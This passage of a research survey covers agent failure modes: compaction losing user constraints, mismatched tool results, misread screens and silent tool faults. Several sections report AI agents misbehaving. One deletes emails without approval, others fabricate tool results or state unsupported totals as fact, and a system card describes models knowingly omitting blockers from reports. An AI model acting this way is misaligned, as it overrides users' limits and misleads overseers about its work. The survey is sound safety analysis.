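Compaction goes further and replaces the history with a summary, usually one that the model writes itself. *KVMem* (2026) explains why this must lose something. If H is the history and C(H) its summary, there can be two histories with

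C(H₁) = C(H₂) and H₁ ≠ H₂.

Suppose one history contains "480 of 500 copied", another contains "500 of 500 copied", and both are summarized as "checked the progress of the copy". An agent can't recover the number by reasoning from the summary. A longer summary would help, but models don't seem to write longer summaries of longer histories. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that summary length hardly changed with input length, so longer histories are compressed more.

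Zahn and Chana had Claude condense 2,000 facts into a summary about 1/37 as long. Afterwards, Claude could answer only 40% of the questions about those facts. For the other 60%, it said it didn't have the information, and it invented nothing. This is fairly reassuring, but Claude was asked directly about the missing facts, whereas an agent in the middle of a task may not realise there is anything to ask.

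Forgotten instructions are harder to recover than forgotten tool results, because an agent can query a tool again but can't look up what the user asked for. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary preserved 81% of the user's constraints. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Compaction barely lowered the scores of recent models on long benchmarks, probably because the models' work was saved in files they could reread.

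Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lost in Context Compaction* how such a loss can lead to an action. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so the agent had a false belief about the user's request. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so forgetting was not the only cause.

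In their larger tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of constraints on average, compared with 81% in real sessions. They mostly used smaller models to write the summaries, and they inserted each constraint into a long conversation on other subjects, where it may have looked unimportant. The 81% figure is probably closer to what users of coding agents experience, though it comes from only 269 constraints.

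### Which result belongs to which request

Agents often send several tool calls at once to save time, and the identifiers that link results to calls don't prevent every mix-up. Suppose an agent checks two folders and receives "500 of 500 copied" and "480 of 500 copied", with no folder named in either result. To tell which copy is complete, the model has to match each result's identifier, an arbitrary string of characters, to a request earlier in the context. If it matches them wrongly, it can delete the wrong folder even though both results were correct. A summary that records the two numbers without the folder names can make the confusion permanent.

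Published measurements of how often these mix-ups happen are hard to find. The nearest evidence is from *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), which reports that models drop tool calls when they have to make too many at once, with a threshold of about 70 for Claude Sonnet 5. Dropped calls could cause mix-ups if an agent matches results to calls by their order. For example, if it needs to check 72 folders but makes only 71 calls, it would assign every result after the missing call to the wrong folder.

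A tool can prevent most of this by restating what it was asked about in its result, as in "photos_2024: 480 of 500 copied". The result is then unambiguous even if the order of results changes, and a summary that copies the line keeps the name with the number.

### One wrong field

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the test copy of a customer database. The agent requests a list of databases and receives 40 records with 12 fields each. Part of the relevant record looks like this:

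```
name: customers-test
id: db-2296
environment: test
copied_from:
    name: customers
    id: db-7741
    environment: production
```

The agent finds the right record and understands that it describes a test copy, but it takes the identifier from the inner block. This is the same kind of mistake as with flight 1406.

| | Correct action | Actual action |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | delete_database | delete_database |
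| Identifier | db-2296 | db-7741 |
| Effect | Removes the test copy | Removes the live customer data |

The agent has read 479 of 480 fields correctly, an accuracy of 99.8%. But the action depends on only one of them.

Most actions depend on several fields, which makes an error more likely. A bank transfer needs the right source account, destination account, amount and currency. If the agent reads each field correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). About one transfer in 25 would contain an error.

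The deletion is also hard to catch. The identifier is valid, so the tool accepts it, and the agent's explanation may correctly name the test copy as the database to delete. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) proposes tracing each value in a tool call back to evidence in the context. That would expose an invented identifier, but db-7741 does appear in the context, so the check must also establish that it belongs to the database the user meant. The tool could make this easier by requiring both a name and an identifier. A request to delete "customers-test" with the identifier db-7741 would then return an error instead of deleting the live database.

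## What do agents get wrong when they read a screen?

An agent's request to delete db-7741 names a database that anyone can look up. Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard, issue commands that contain much less information. A typical one is `click(450, 320)`, which clicks 450 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 320 from the top.

### From a screenshot to a click

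A computer-use agent observes the screen through screenshots. The model interprets each screenshot, decides what to click and outputs an estimate of the target's coordinates. The harness then moves the mouse there, clicks and takes the next screenshot. Researchers use the term "grounding" for locating a described element, such as "the Save button", on the screen.

Deciding what to press and finding it on the screen are different skills, and some systems use a different model for each. Because GPT-4.1 planned well, *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had it describe the next action in words, then passed the description to a second model that was better at finding the coordinates.

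*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He et al., 2026) points out that `click(450, 320)` means nothing without the screenshot. The same click might save a document in one program and delete it in another. An administrator can forbid an agent to call `delete_database`, but a rule about `click(450, 320)` is useless unless the software that enforces it knows what is at that point on the screen. Anyone who reads the log afterwards needs the same information to tell what the click did.

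### Missed targets and imaginary buttons

In the simplest error, the agent chooses the right element but gets the coordinates wrong. Xie and colleagues saw this often with "Save" buttons and browser tabs. The clicks landed on adverts or neighbouring icons, and some agents repeated the same wrong click several times.

Agents are much more likely to miss small targets. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's clicks have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 8 pixels both horizontally and vertically. It would hit a button 80 pixels wide and 30 high about 94% of the time, but a toolbar icon 16 pixels square only 47% of the time. A miss on a crowded toolbar is also more likely to press something else.

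A click that misses by a few pixels can have a large effect, as a stray space can in a typed command. If "Archive" and "Delete" are side by side, a click one pixel over the border triggers the wrong command.

The harness can also cause a click to miss. On some high-resolution displays, the screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system for the mouse. If a model correctly finds a button at (900, 640) in the image, the click has to go to (450, 320). *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes confusion between such coordinate systems as a common failure.

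Agents sometimes try to act on a target that doesn't exist. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a list of errors drawn from earlier research. For example, an agent might expect an "Export" button because similar programs have one, and click where it would normally be. The list also includes typing without first selecting the search field, so the text may go somewhere else or nowhere.

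### Misread and outdated screens

An agent can also click where it meant to and still be wrong about the state of the program. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent that entered a formula in a spreadsheet's "Total Hours" column instead of "Total Earned". Xie and colleagues describe agents that kept trying to save a file they had already saved.

Agents also misread greyed-out buttons and loading pages. Liu, Zhong and Shi note that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without making clear whether it belongs to a button that currently works. If an agent clicks a disabled "Send" button and doesn't check the result, it may report that it sent a message when it didn't. A page that is still loading may show an empty list, and an agent could conclude that there are no unpaid invoices.

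In other cases the agent reads the screenshot correctly, but the screen changes before the click. Suppose an agent wants to delete an advert from an inbox that lists the newest messages first. While the model is deciding, a new message arrives and pushes the advert down one row. The click now deletes the message that used to be above the advert. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Liu and colleagues put a model's reasoning time, during which the screen can change, at 0.2 seconds to tens of seconds per step.

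*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, includes six tasks in which the screen keeps changing, such as a booking form with a moving pop-up. The test waits three seconds after every action so that pages can load, but the screen can still change while the model generates its next action.

Some agents send several actions at once, which could make outdated screens more of a problem. Unless a batch includes a fresh screenshot, its later clicks rely on an image taken before the earlier ones. But batching also means fewer turns, and so fewer long pauses while the model reasons. With batching, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls in 103 turns, or almost five per turn. In *OSWorld 2.0*, it completed 20.6% of tasks with batching and 18.5% without, a difference of only about two tasks out of 108.

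### The visual confused deputy

Liu and colleagues call it a "visual confused deputy" when an agent means to click one element and its click lands on another. In their notation, the model sees an image s′ and chooses an action a = f(s′) aimed at the element e_perceived. The coordinates in a correspond to the element e_actual on the real display. The event occurs when

e_actual ≠ e_perceived.

Bad aim and outdated screens can both cause this, and so can an attacker who tampers with the screenshot before it reaches the model.

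The name adapts "confused deputy", Norm Hardy's 1988 term for a program that misuses its own permissions on someone else's behalf. A computer-use agent usually has the user's permissions, so a button it presses by mistake works as if the user had pressed it. Acceptance, one of the four stages between a wrong result and lasting harm, is therefore often automatic. Some programs ask for confirmation before a deletion, but the agent may answer that prompt itself.

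The definition excludes some errors in reading a screen. If an agent means to press "Send" and does press it, the event hasn't occurred, even if the button was disabled or the message had already gone out. The definition also doesn't require harm, so a click that lands on empty background counts.

### How many failures come from bad aim?

Liu and colleagues write that 56.7% of computer-use agents' actions miss their target, citing *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025). That paper doesn't report a rate of missed clicks. Its best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 43.3% of the tasks, so the 56.7% is probably the share of tasks that model failed for any reason. The figure is also implausible as a miss rate. An agent that missed 56.7% of the time would hit ten targets in a row about once in 4,300 attempts, yet Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 20 steps per task, which leaves room for some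 retries but hardly enough to make up for that many misses.

Choi and colleagues did try to separate bad aim from other errors. They ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, on 316 desktop tasks from OSWorld, an older and easier test than *OSWorld 2.0*, and on 50 website tasks from WebForge. Another model then labelled the errors in the records. It could count an error as bad aim only if the agent had named the correct target in its written reasoning. On the desktop tasks, the researchers also gave the agent full screenshots from similar past tasks as examples.

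| Type of error in the desktop tasks | No examples | With old screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task or the next step | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| Misread the screen | 73.1% | 69.6% |
| Missed a command hidden in a menu or behind a shortcut | 67.1% | 78.8% |
| Right target, wrong coordinates | 27.5% | 36.1% |

The old screenshots helped the agent understand where it was but made its aim worse, perhaps because they filled its context with irrelevant detail. On the web tasks, without examples, the share with bad aim was 70.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the many small targets packed close together on web pages.

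The percentages add up to well over 100% because a task can have several labels, so they don't show which error made a task fail. For example, an agent may miss a button, try again and then fail because it misunderstood the request. The web result also comes from only 50 tasks. Still, on the desktop, misreading the screen was far more common than clicking in the wrong place.

*OSWorld 2.0* supports the same conclusion for stronger models. It reports that agents could usually carry out single actions but lost track of the task as a whole. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim, find employee details in an old report and respond to a new email that changes what it should claim. The agents often dropped requirements, overlooked new information or skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

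### Scores in 2026

*ScreenSpot-Pro*, introduced in 2025, tests grounding separately from planning. Models must find elements, many of them small, in high-resolution screenshots from 23 professional applications. The best model at the time scored 18.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra therefore still misses about one target in 14, though these screens are harder than most.

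OSWorld measures whether an agent finishes whole tasks. In Jia and colleagues' 2025 test, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 40.1% of them using only the mouse and keyboard. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists scores on a revised version of OSWorld. In August 2026, it listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%.

Those tasks take a person a median of about two minutes, compared with about 1.6 hours for the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. When that test came out in June 2026, the best agent finished 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. Steel.dev, which collects later results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% and 77.9% on the same measures, though Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading. It also lists GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% of the partial credit on a subset of tasks that need no internet access.

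The gap between 92.7% on single targets and 41.7% on long tasks fits the finding that hitting the right target is no longer the main obstacle. But the scores come from different models, and even a small miss rate adds up over hundreds of steps.

### Wrong clicks and harm

None of these scores measures harm. An agent that misses a button and gives up does no damage, but an agent that completes its task may have deleted something along the way.

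OS-Harm, a 2025 safety test for computer-use agents, measures harm directly, but much of that harm has causes other than perception errors. Liu and colleagues rebuilt 13 of its scenarios, seven of them harmful. The agent clearly hit the wrong target in only one of the seven, where it meant to press "Cancel" but pressed "Install Now". In three, the user had asked for the harmful action. In two others, the harm came from which file the agent attached or selected, so the agent might have pressed the right button with the wrong file highlighted. Seven hand-picked cases can't show how common wrong clicks are in practice.

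*OSWorld 2.0* added checks for harmful side effects to some of its tasks. One agent published a project without noticing that a file in it contained a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. The second agent had read the screen correctly, so better perception would not have helped.

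OpenAI's internal safety test uses computer tasks chosen because they tend to provoke bad behaviour. Comparing its results with those from *ScreenSpot-Pro* gives a rough idea of how closely harmful behaviour is related to how accurately agents locate targets on a screen.

| Model | Targets missed on *ScreenSpot-Pro* | Score on the safety test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.1% | 22.0% |
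| Claude Fable 5 | 12.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.3% | 2.4% |

Claude Fable 5 missed 45% fewer targets than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its safety score was only 17% lower. GPT-6 Astra missed 43% fewer targets than Claude Fable 5, and its safety score was 87% lower. Differences in aim therefore can't explain most of the differences in safety. The comparison covers only three models, and the company that ran it makes two of them. Claude Fable 5's figure for missed targets comes from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The tasks were chosen to provoke trouble, so the scores don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

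### Acting without coordinates

Many programs also accept commands through a program interface, which lets an agent name a file or a spreadsheet column instead of pointing at it. Jia and colleagues gave agents 158 such tools in addition to the mouse and keyboard. With up to 50 steps per task, the success rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 12.8% to 25.2%, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 40.1% to 43.3%.

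The tools removed the need to aim but introduced new errors. One agent, asked to turn a picture of a receipt into a PDF, guessed that the file was called "receipt.jpg". No such file existed, so the agent listed the folder and converted "OIP.jpg" without opening it to check. This was the right file, but the agent could easily have converted the wrong one if the folder had contained two pictures with similarly uninformative names. Another agent gave the wrong position several times when copying slides. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5% when it had to choose among all 158 tools instead of a selection for the current program.

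An agent that works mostly through code may also miss what only the screen shows. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and program interfaces. It did well where programs offered a clear structure, but less well when requirements appeared only on the screen while it was working.

Agents can also use the accessibility data that operating systems provide for screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind users. This data lists buttons and text fields with their names, positions and states, such as enabled or selected. Liu, Zhong and Shi built a tool that uses this data first, then text recognised in the screenshot, and the raw image only as a last resort. With it, OpenAI's Codex succeeded on 50.0% of Mac tasks, up from 41.1%. The gain was about ten percentage points where programs provided good accessibility data and under six where they didn't.

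Accessibility data can show whether a greyed-out "Send" button is disabled when the screenshot leaves this unclear. It can also let the agent press a button without using coordinates, so the press still works if the button has moved a few pixels. But real programs often provide accessibility data that is incomplete, out of date or misleading, and drawing areas and remote desktops may provide almost none. If a programmer has mistakenly labelled the "Delete" button "Archive" in this data, an agent that relies on the label will press "Delete" when it means to archive, even though the screenshot shows the right word.

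## Do agents notice when a tool result is wrong?

A silent fault is a false result that looks normal, such as a "Delete" button labelled "Archive" in a program's accessibility data. Researchers test whether agents notice such faults through fault injection, which means breaking part of a system on purpose and watching what happens. Four studies from 2026 did this to the tools that agents call, and in all of them agents often carried on with a wrong result if no error message came with it. The studies' figures differ widely, partly because they counted different things.

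### Error messages and wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. Each trial contained at most one fault, and later calls worked normally. Three kinds of fault were loud: a call timed out, a tool became unavailable, or a tool rejected a call as if a developer had renamed one of its parameters. In the fourth kind, which was silent, the tool returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one entry missing.

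Another language model then read the tool result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It wasn't told which trials contained faults. It also judged trials without faults, because agents sometimes report problems that don't exist.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Trial ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
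| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool unavailable | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents missed about 41% of the wrong values. The real share may be higher, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the call had worked. If such false alarms are equally common when the value is wrong, agents actually noticed only about 44% of the wrong values. They noticed the three loud faults almost equally often, even though these faults require quite different responses, which suggests that agents react to the error message itself.

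The last column needs a baseline because models don't produce the same output every time. Even two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that, only an unavailable tool clearly made things worse. Wrong values appeared to have little effect, but Kraishan compared only the state of the environment, such as its files and bookings. That comparison misses errors that leave the environment unchanged, such as when an agent reads a wrong account balance and passes it on to the user.

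Agents also don't always recover from the faults they notice. They reached the fault-free state in 55.6% of trials in which they noticed a problem and 55.7% of trials in which they didn't. These figures combine different kinds of fault, and within any one kind, agents recovered somewhat more often when they noticed the problem, though partly because some models were better at both noticing and recovering. In *AgentRobustBench*, which mostly tests small models, an error message on the first tool call lowered accuracy by roughly 30%, even though the agent only had to call the correct tool again.

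### Incomplete data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. The tasks used real files, databases and a local web server instead of simulations. Many of the faults persisted when the agent repeated the call, but every task had another route to the right answer.

They sorted the final answers into correct answers, honest failures (such as reporting that the data was unavailable) and fabrications. A fabrication is any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact, even if the agent invented nothing. In one run, for example, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file, and the agent correctly summed those rows but reported the result, $32,000, as the total revenue. The true total was $48,750.

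| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Wrong answer stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 got almost as many answers right as DeepSeek-V4, but about half of its failures were confident wrong answers, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek-V4's.

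Incomplete results were the most misleading fault for every agent. Overall, they led to confident wrong answers in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied permission to read a file. The incomplete-data fault left the result unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example because the result had only one row, so the rate for results that really were incomplete is probably higher.

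Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the kind of fault matters more than the model. The kind of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in confident wrong answers and the model explained 3.8%, so most of the variation between runs had other causes.

They attribute the wrong answers to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts bad data on first contact and builds its answer on it. When a persistent fault produced a visible error, agents that retried the same call at least three times gave confident wrong answers in only 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that agents try repeatedly to fix a fault, get confused and finally make something up. When the data was incomplete or garbled, agents rarely retried, repeating the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs.

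These retry counts don't prove that accepting the data caused the wrong answers, because an agent that gets the same error message three times also has more reason to report failure. A separate experiment by Kaynar and colleagues provides better evidence because it changed only what the tool returned and kept the task, the tool and the timing of the fault the same. Incomplete data led to confident wrong answers in 35.2% of runs, a valid but empty result in 19.8%, and a message that the data was unavailable in 16.0%. For DeepSeek-V4, the figures were 25% for incomplete data and zero for the message. Llama 3.1 8B gave a wrong answer about a third of the time in both cases, so silently accepting incomplete data explains little of its behaviour.

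### A true answer to the wrong question

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a fault in which the tool itself works correctly. The harness changed one argument in the agent's first tool call before running it. For example, the agent asked for the weather in London, but the tool received a request for Manchester. The reply was accurate for Manchester, so the agent made an error if it applied the reply to London.

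Gurram compared each of these runs with a run of the same task by the same model without the change. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the error rate was 52.4% without the change and 74.5% with it. The agent was wrong only with the change in 286 pairs and only without it in 47, which shows how much the results vary by chance.

Many of these agents never made a working call that the change could have affected. In the 376 pairs where the agent in the altered run made at least one call and none of its calls failed, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents failed 186 of the 277 tasks they had solved without the change. This larger increase applies to a group selected by what agents did after the change, which may include a larger share of tasks or models for which calls tend to work.

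Agents may have noticed a problem in some of the tasks they got wrong. Of the 286 tasks that agents got wrong only with the change, the agent refused to answer in 39, which may have been a sensible reaction to a strange result. In 157 of the 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 135 of those 157 it also reported values that the correct tool result didn't support.

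Error rates rose by only 0.6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.9 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 25 to 36 points for the other five models. These small increases may not mean that the two models resisted the altered arguments, because an altered argument can't mislead an agent if the call never runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs. GPT-4o-mini ran none in 95, and in 79 it made at least one call that the tool rejected as invalid. An earlier version of the paper reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash had rejected 95% of the altered calls.

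The seven models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini, date from 2025 or earlier. The harness also made their work harder because it didn't list the parameters each tool expected. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when there was no fault rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

An earlier experiment by Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, suggests why wrong arguments are hard to catch. They interrupted an agent partway through a task, added a faulty tool call to its history and let it continue. In eight of nine models, a wrong argument lowered the completion rate more than a call to the wrong tool did. This may be because a reply from the wrong tool looks out of place, while a reply to a wrong argument, such as the wrong city, has the form the agent expects. With wrong arguments, GPT-4o's completion rate fell by only 2.4 points. The rate for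 the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 fell by 13.0 points, almost as much as the 13.6-point drop for the version a tenth of its size.

### How the scoring changes the result

An altered argument may or may not seem to matter, depending on who or what grades the answers. Gurram graded the same 1,085 pairs in several ways.

| Scoring method | Increase in errors, all pairs | Increase where the altered call ran cleanly |
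|---|---|---|
| Program that checks calls, changes and answers | +22.0 points | +44.7 points |
| One language model, GPT-4o-mini | +4.6 points | +13.6 points |
| Majority of three language models | +2.5 points | +9.6 points |
| Matching words against a reference text | −3.2 points | −9.6 points |

The panel of three language models had to compare each answer with a reference text, but the references only described the task. One was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't include a temperature, so the panel couldn't tell whether the temperature in an answer was right. Even without the altered argument, it marked 67.2% of the answers wrong, which left few that could change from right to wrong. With the altered argument, it marked 69.7% wrong. Word matching did even worse, because an answer about the wrong city can still contain most of the expected words.

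The program could do better because the tools were simulated and always gave the same reply to the same request. It worked out what the correct calls would have returned, then checked whether the agent had made those calls and reported those values.

Human graders had the same problem as the language models. Three people, who had seen only the task descriptions, graded 100 runs and agreed unanimously on 91. In 18 runs, their majority disagreed with the program. When Gurram compared these runs with the correct tool results, the program was right in 16, the people were right in none, and two were unclear. The program isn't a fully independent standard, because Gurram developed its rules partly while looking at the same data. But in 8 of the 18 runs, the agent had described a plausible result without running a tool, which no one could detect from the answer alone.

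Language models can grade reliably when they are given the correct answer. Kaynar and colleagues asked two models to sort runs by type of behaviour, such as drifting from the goal or retrying endlessly, and the models agreed on only 67% of the runs. When the same two models compared final answers with known correct ones, they agreed on 94%.

### Does checking change the answer?

An agent that doubts a result can often look at the underlying data. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested whether agents do this and whether it helps. In their test, ToxicBench, agents answer questions about small tables, most with fewer than ten rows. Software between the agent and the tool falsifies a result but leaves the table unchanged. For example, the agent asks which store had the highest revenue and receives the right amount, $450,000, with the wrong store's name. The agent can find this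 error by reading the table, but not by checking whether the amount is plausible.

Agents using a GPT model in three different harnesses solved 92–99% of 118 tasks when the tool results were correct and 59–67% when software tried to falsify one. In 14–26% of the runs where it tried, the software found no suitable result to falsify, so a false result lowered the success rate by more than these averages suggest. Tao and Yin compared three models on 34 numerical tasks in one of the harnesses. All three scored 100% with correct results. With false ones, GPT-5.4-mini fell to 32%, Qwen3.6-35B to 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 68%.

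Averaged over models and harnesses, agents checked for new evidence in only about 20% of the runs where the tool had given a wrong total, ranking or label, but in 67% of the runs where the description of the data was outdated. For most kinds of error, agents recovered in almost the same share of runs as they checked, so those that checked usually seem to have recovered, at least when only the first result was false.

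A second attempt can work as well as a deliberate check. When tools returned false results, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 89% of the tasks right in one attempt. It got 100% when it started again from scratch and Tao and Yin counted only the second answer, and 90% when they showed it the first answer and told it to verify that answer. But human graders who reviewed 20 of the tasks scored both methods at 100%, so the gap may come from the automatic scoring. The second attempt succeeded because the software had falsified only one result, and later calls returned correct data.

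In a controlled version with 24 tasks from public tables, the agent first answered from false data and then got a second attempt. It was right in 95 of 96 second attempts when the tool returned correct data and in none of 96 when the tool repeated the false data. Whether the agent started again or reviewed its first answer made almost no difference.

Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which the software could falsify several results, including those of the agent's checks. In 101 of them, the agent checked but still gave the false answer. In 78 of those cases, every check had returned false data. In the other 23, at least one result was genuine, but the automatic scoring found the correct answer in a genuine result only once. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents ignore correct information they have received.

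### More reasoning and explicit reminders

Kraishan compared three pairs of related models, each with one model that reasons at length before it acts and one that doesn't. The reasoning models treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often. This gap was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, and too small to be reliable for DeepSeek. The reasoning models were also 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. Neither difference clearly affected how often they recovered.

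Kraishan's result seems to conflict with Kaynar and colleagues' finding that reasoning helped. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. But they compared the same models with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared models that also differed in their training.

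Kraishan's measure also depends on what the agent writes, so an agent that notices a problem but doesn't mention it counts as not noticing. A reasoning model might do this more often if it works out a response before writing its message. That would fit the more frequent changes of action, but the study can't confirm it.

Reminding agents to look for problems in tool results did little. When Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, they noticed 59.6% of the wrong values, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never to make up a value. This lowered the rate of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but when the data was incomplete, the rate rose from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats incomplete data as complete doesn't apply the instruction.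 A monitor that checked the agents' answers also helped least when data was incomplete.

### Results from tools that never ran

In the sales example, the agent based its wrong total on rows that a tool had returned. Gurram studied fabrication in a narrower sense, looking for answers that reported a tool's result or action when the agent had received no output from any tool. Among 13 models, the share of runs with such answers ranged from zero for GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are minimums because the rule used to find fabrications missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

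Much of this came from the harness. Developers can make a model stop after writing a tool call by defining a stop sequence, a piece of text at which the harness cuts off the model's output. Gurram's harness had none, so a model could write a tool call and continue to a final answer. The harness then accepted that answer and ended the run without carrying out the call, so the user received the model's prediction of the tool's result.

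In the altered-argument tests, Gurram had full records for 469 runs without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written a call and a final answer together, and the harness didn't run the call. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 called tools in 61% of runs with this harness, but in 93.5% when it could use a built-in format for tool calls. A harness could prevent most of these fabrications by using such a format, adding a stop sequence or rejecting any final answer that follows a call it hasn't run.

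The model still matters, since GPT-4o fabricated nothing in the same harness. Other harnesses can have similar problems. In Kraishan's trials, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls as ordinary text in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, and those calls never ran either.

Simulated tools don't seem to be the cause. In a pilot on a separate set of tasks, four OpenAI models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

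### Noticing a problem without reporting it

An agent may also know that something went wrong and not report it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which reviews the card's main findings, says the models knew about the obstacles they left out.

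An agent that notices a problem but doesn't report it can cause a perception error in whoever relies on its report, even though it made none itself. Suppose an agent has to add up twelve monthly sales files, finds only eleven and reports the total without mentioning the gap. The user now believes the total covers all twelve months, just as if the agent had overlooked the missing file. If the user is another agent, it may act on that total.

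Some agents notice a faulty tool result but don't report it, which makes it harder to measure how often agents notice faults. Someone who reads only the final report can't tell whether the agent missed the problem or left it out. The two cases need different remedies, because better error messages won't help an agent that already understood the error.

### Comparing the four experiments

The effect of silent faults seems to range from almost nothing to a loss of several tens of percentage points, depending on the experiment.

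| Study | What the agent received | What counted as success | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | One wrong value | Same final state as in a fault-free run | 63.3% | 60.4% |
| Gurram | The result of an altered request | Right calls, changes and answer | 47.6% | 25.5% |
| Tao and Yin | A false result, with the source data intact | Right answer | 92–99% | 59–67% |
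| Kaynar and colleagues | Incomplete data | Right answer | – | 39.5% |

Kraishan's small difference doesn't contradict the other results, because Kraishan counted a wrong answer to the user as a failure only if the agent also changed something it shouldn't have. Gurram counted either one as a failure. The two therefore measure different harms, such as misleading a manager with a false sales total or deleting a folder after a false "500 of 500 copied" message.

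The faults also differed in whether repeating the call would fix them. In Kraishan's study, each wrong value occurred once, and a repeated call would have returned the right one. The same was true in most of Tao and Yin's trials. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, a repeated call returned incomplete data again, so the agent had to find another source.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in three of the studies, and its scores depended heavily on such details. With false tool results, it answered 89% of Tao and Yin's questions correctly in a single attempt, but it answered only 62.9% of Kaynar and colleagues' questions correctly across all the faults they tested. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the first set of questions concerned tables small enough to read at a glance and the second required several tools.

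None of the four tested the strongest models of late 2026. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest that better models make fewer of these errors, but DeepSeek-V4 still gave confident wrong answers in 27.2% of its runs with incomplete data.

The researchers also introduced the faults themselves, so the rates they report don't show how often real tools return false results. If a silent fault occurs in one call in 10,000 and the agent accepts half of them, it accepts a false result once in 20,000 calls. If a stale cache affects every call to one service, the same agent could be wrong about that service all day. Most of the tasks were short, so they don't show what happens when an agent accepts a wrong result early and works from it for hundreds of steps.

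## Do errors accumulate over a long task?

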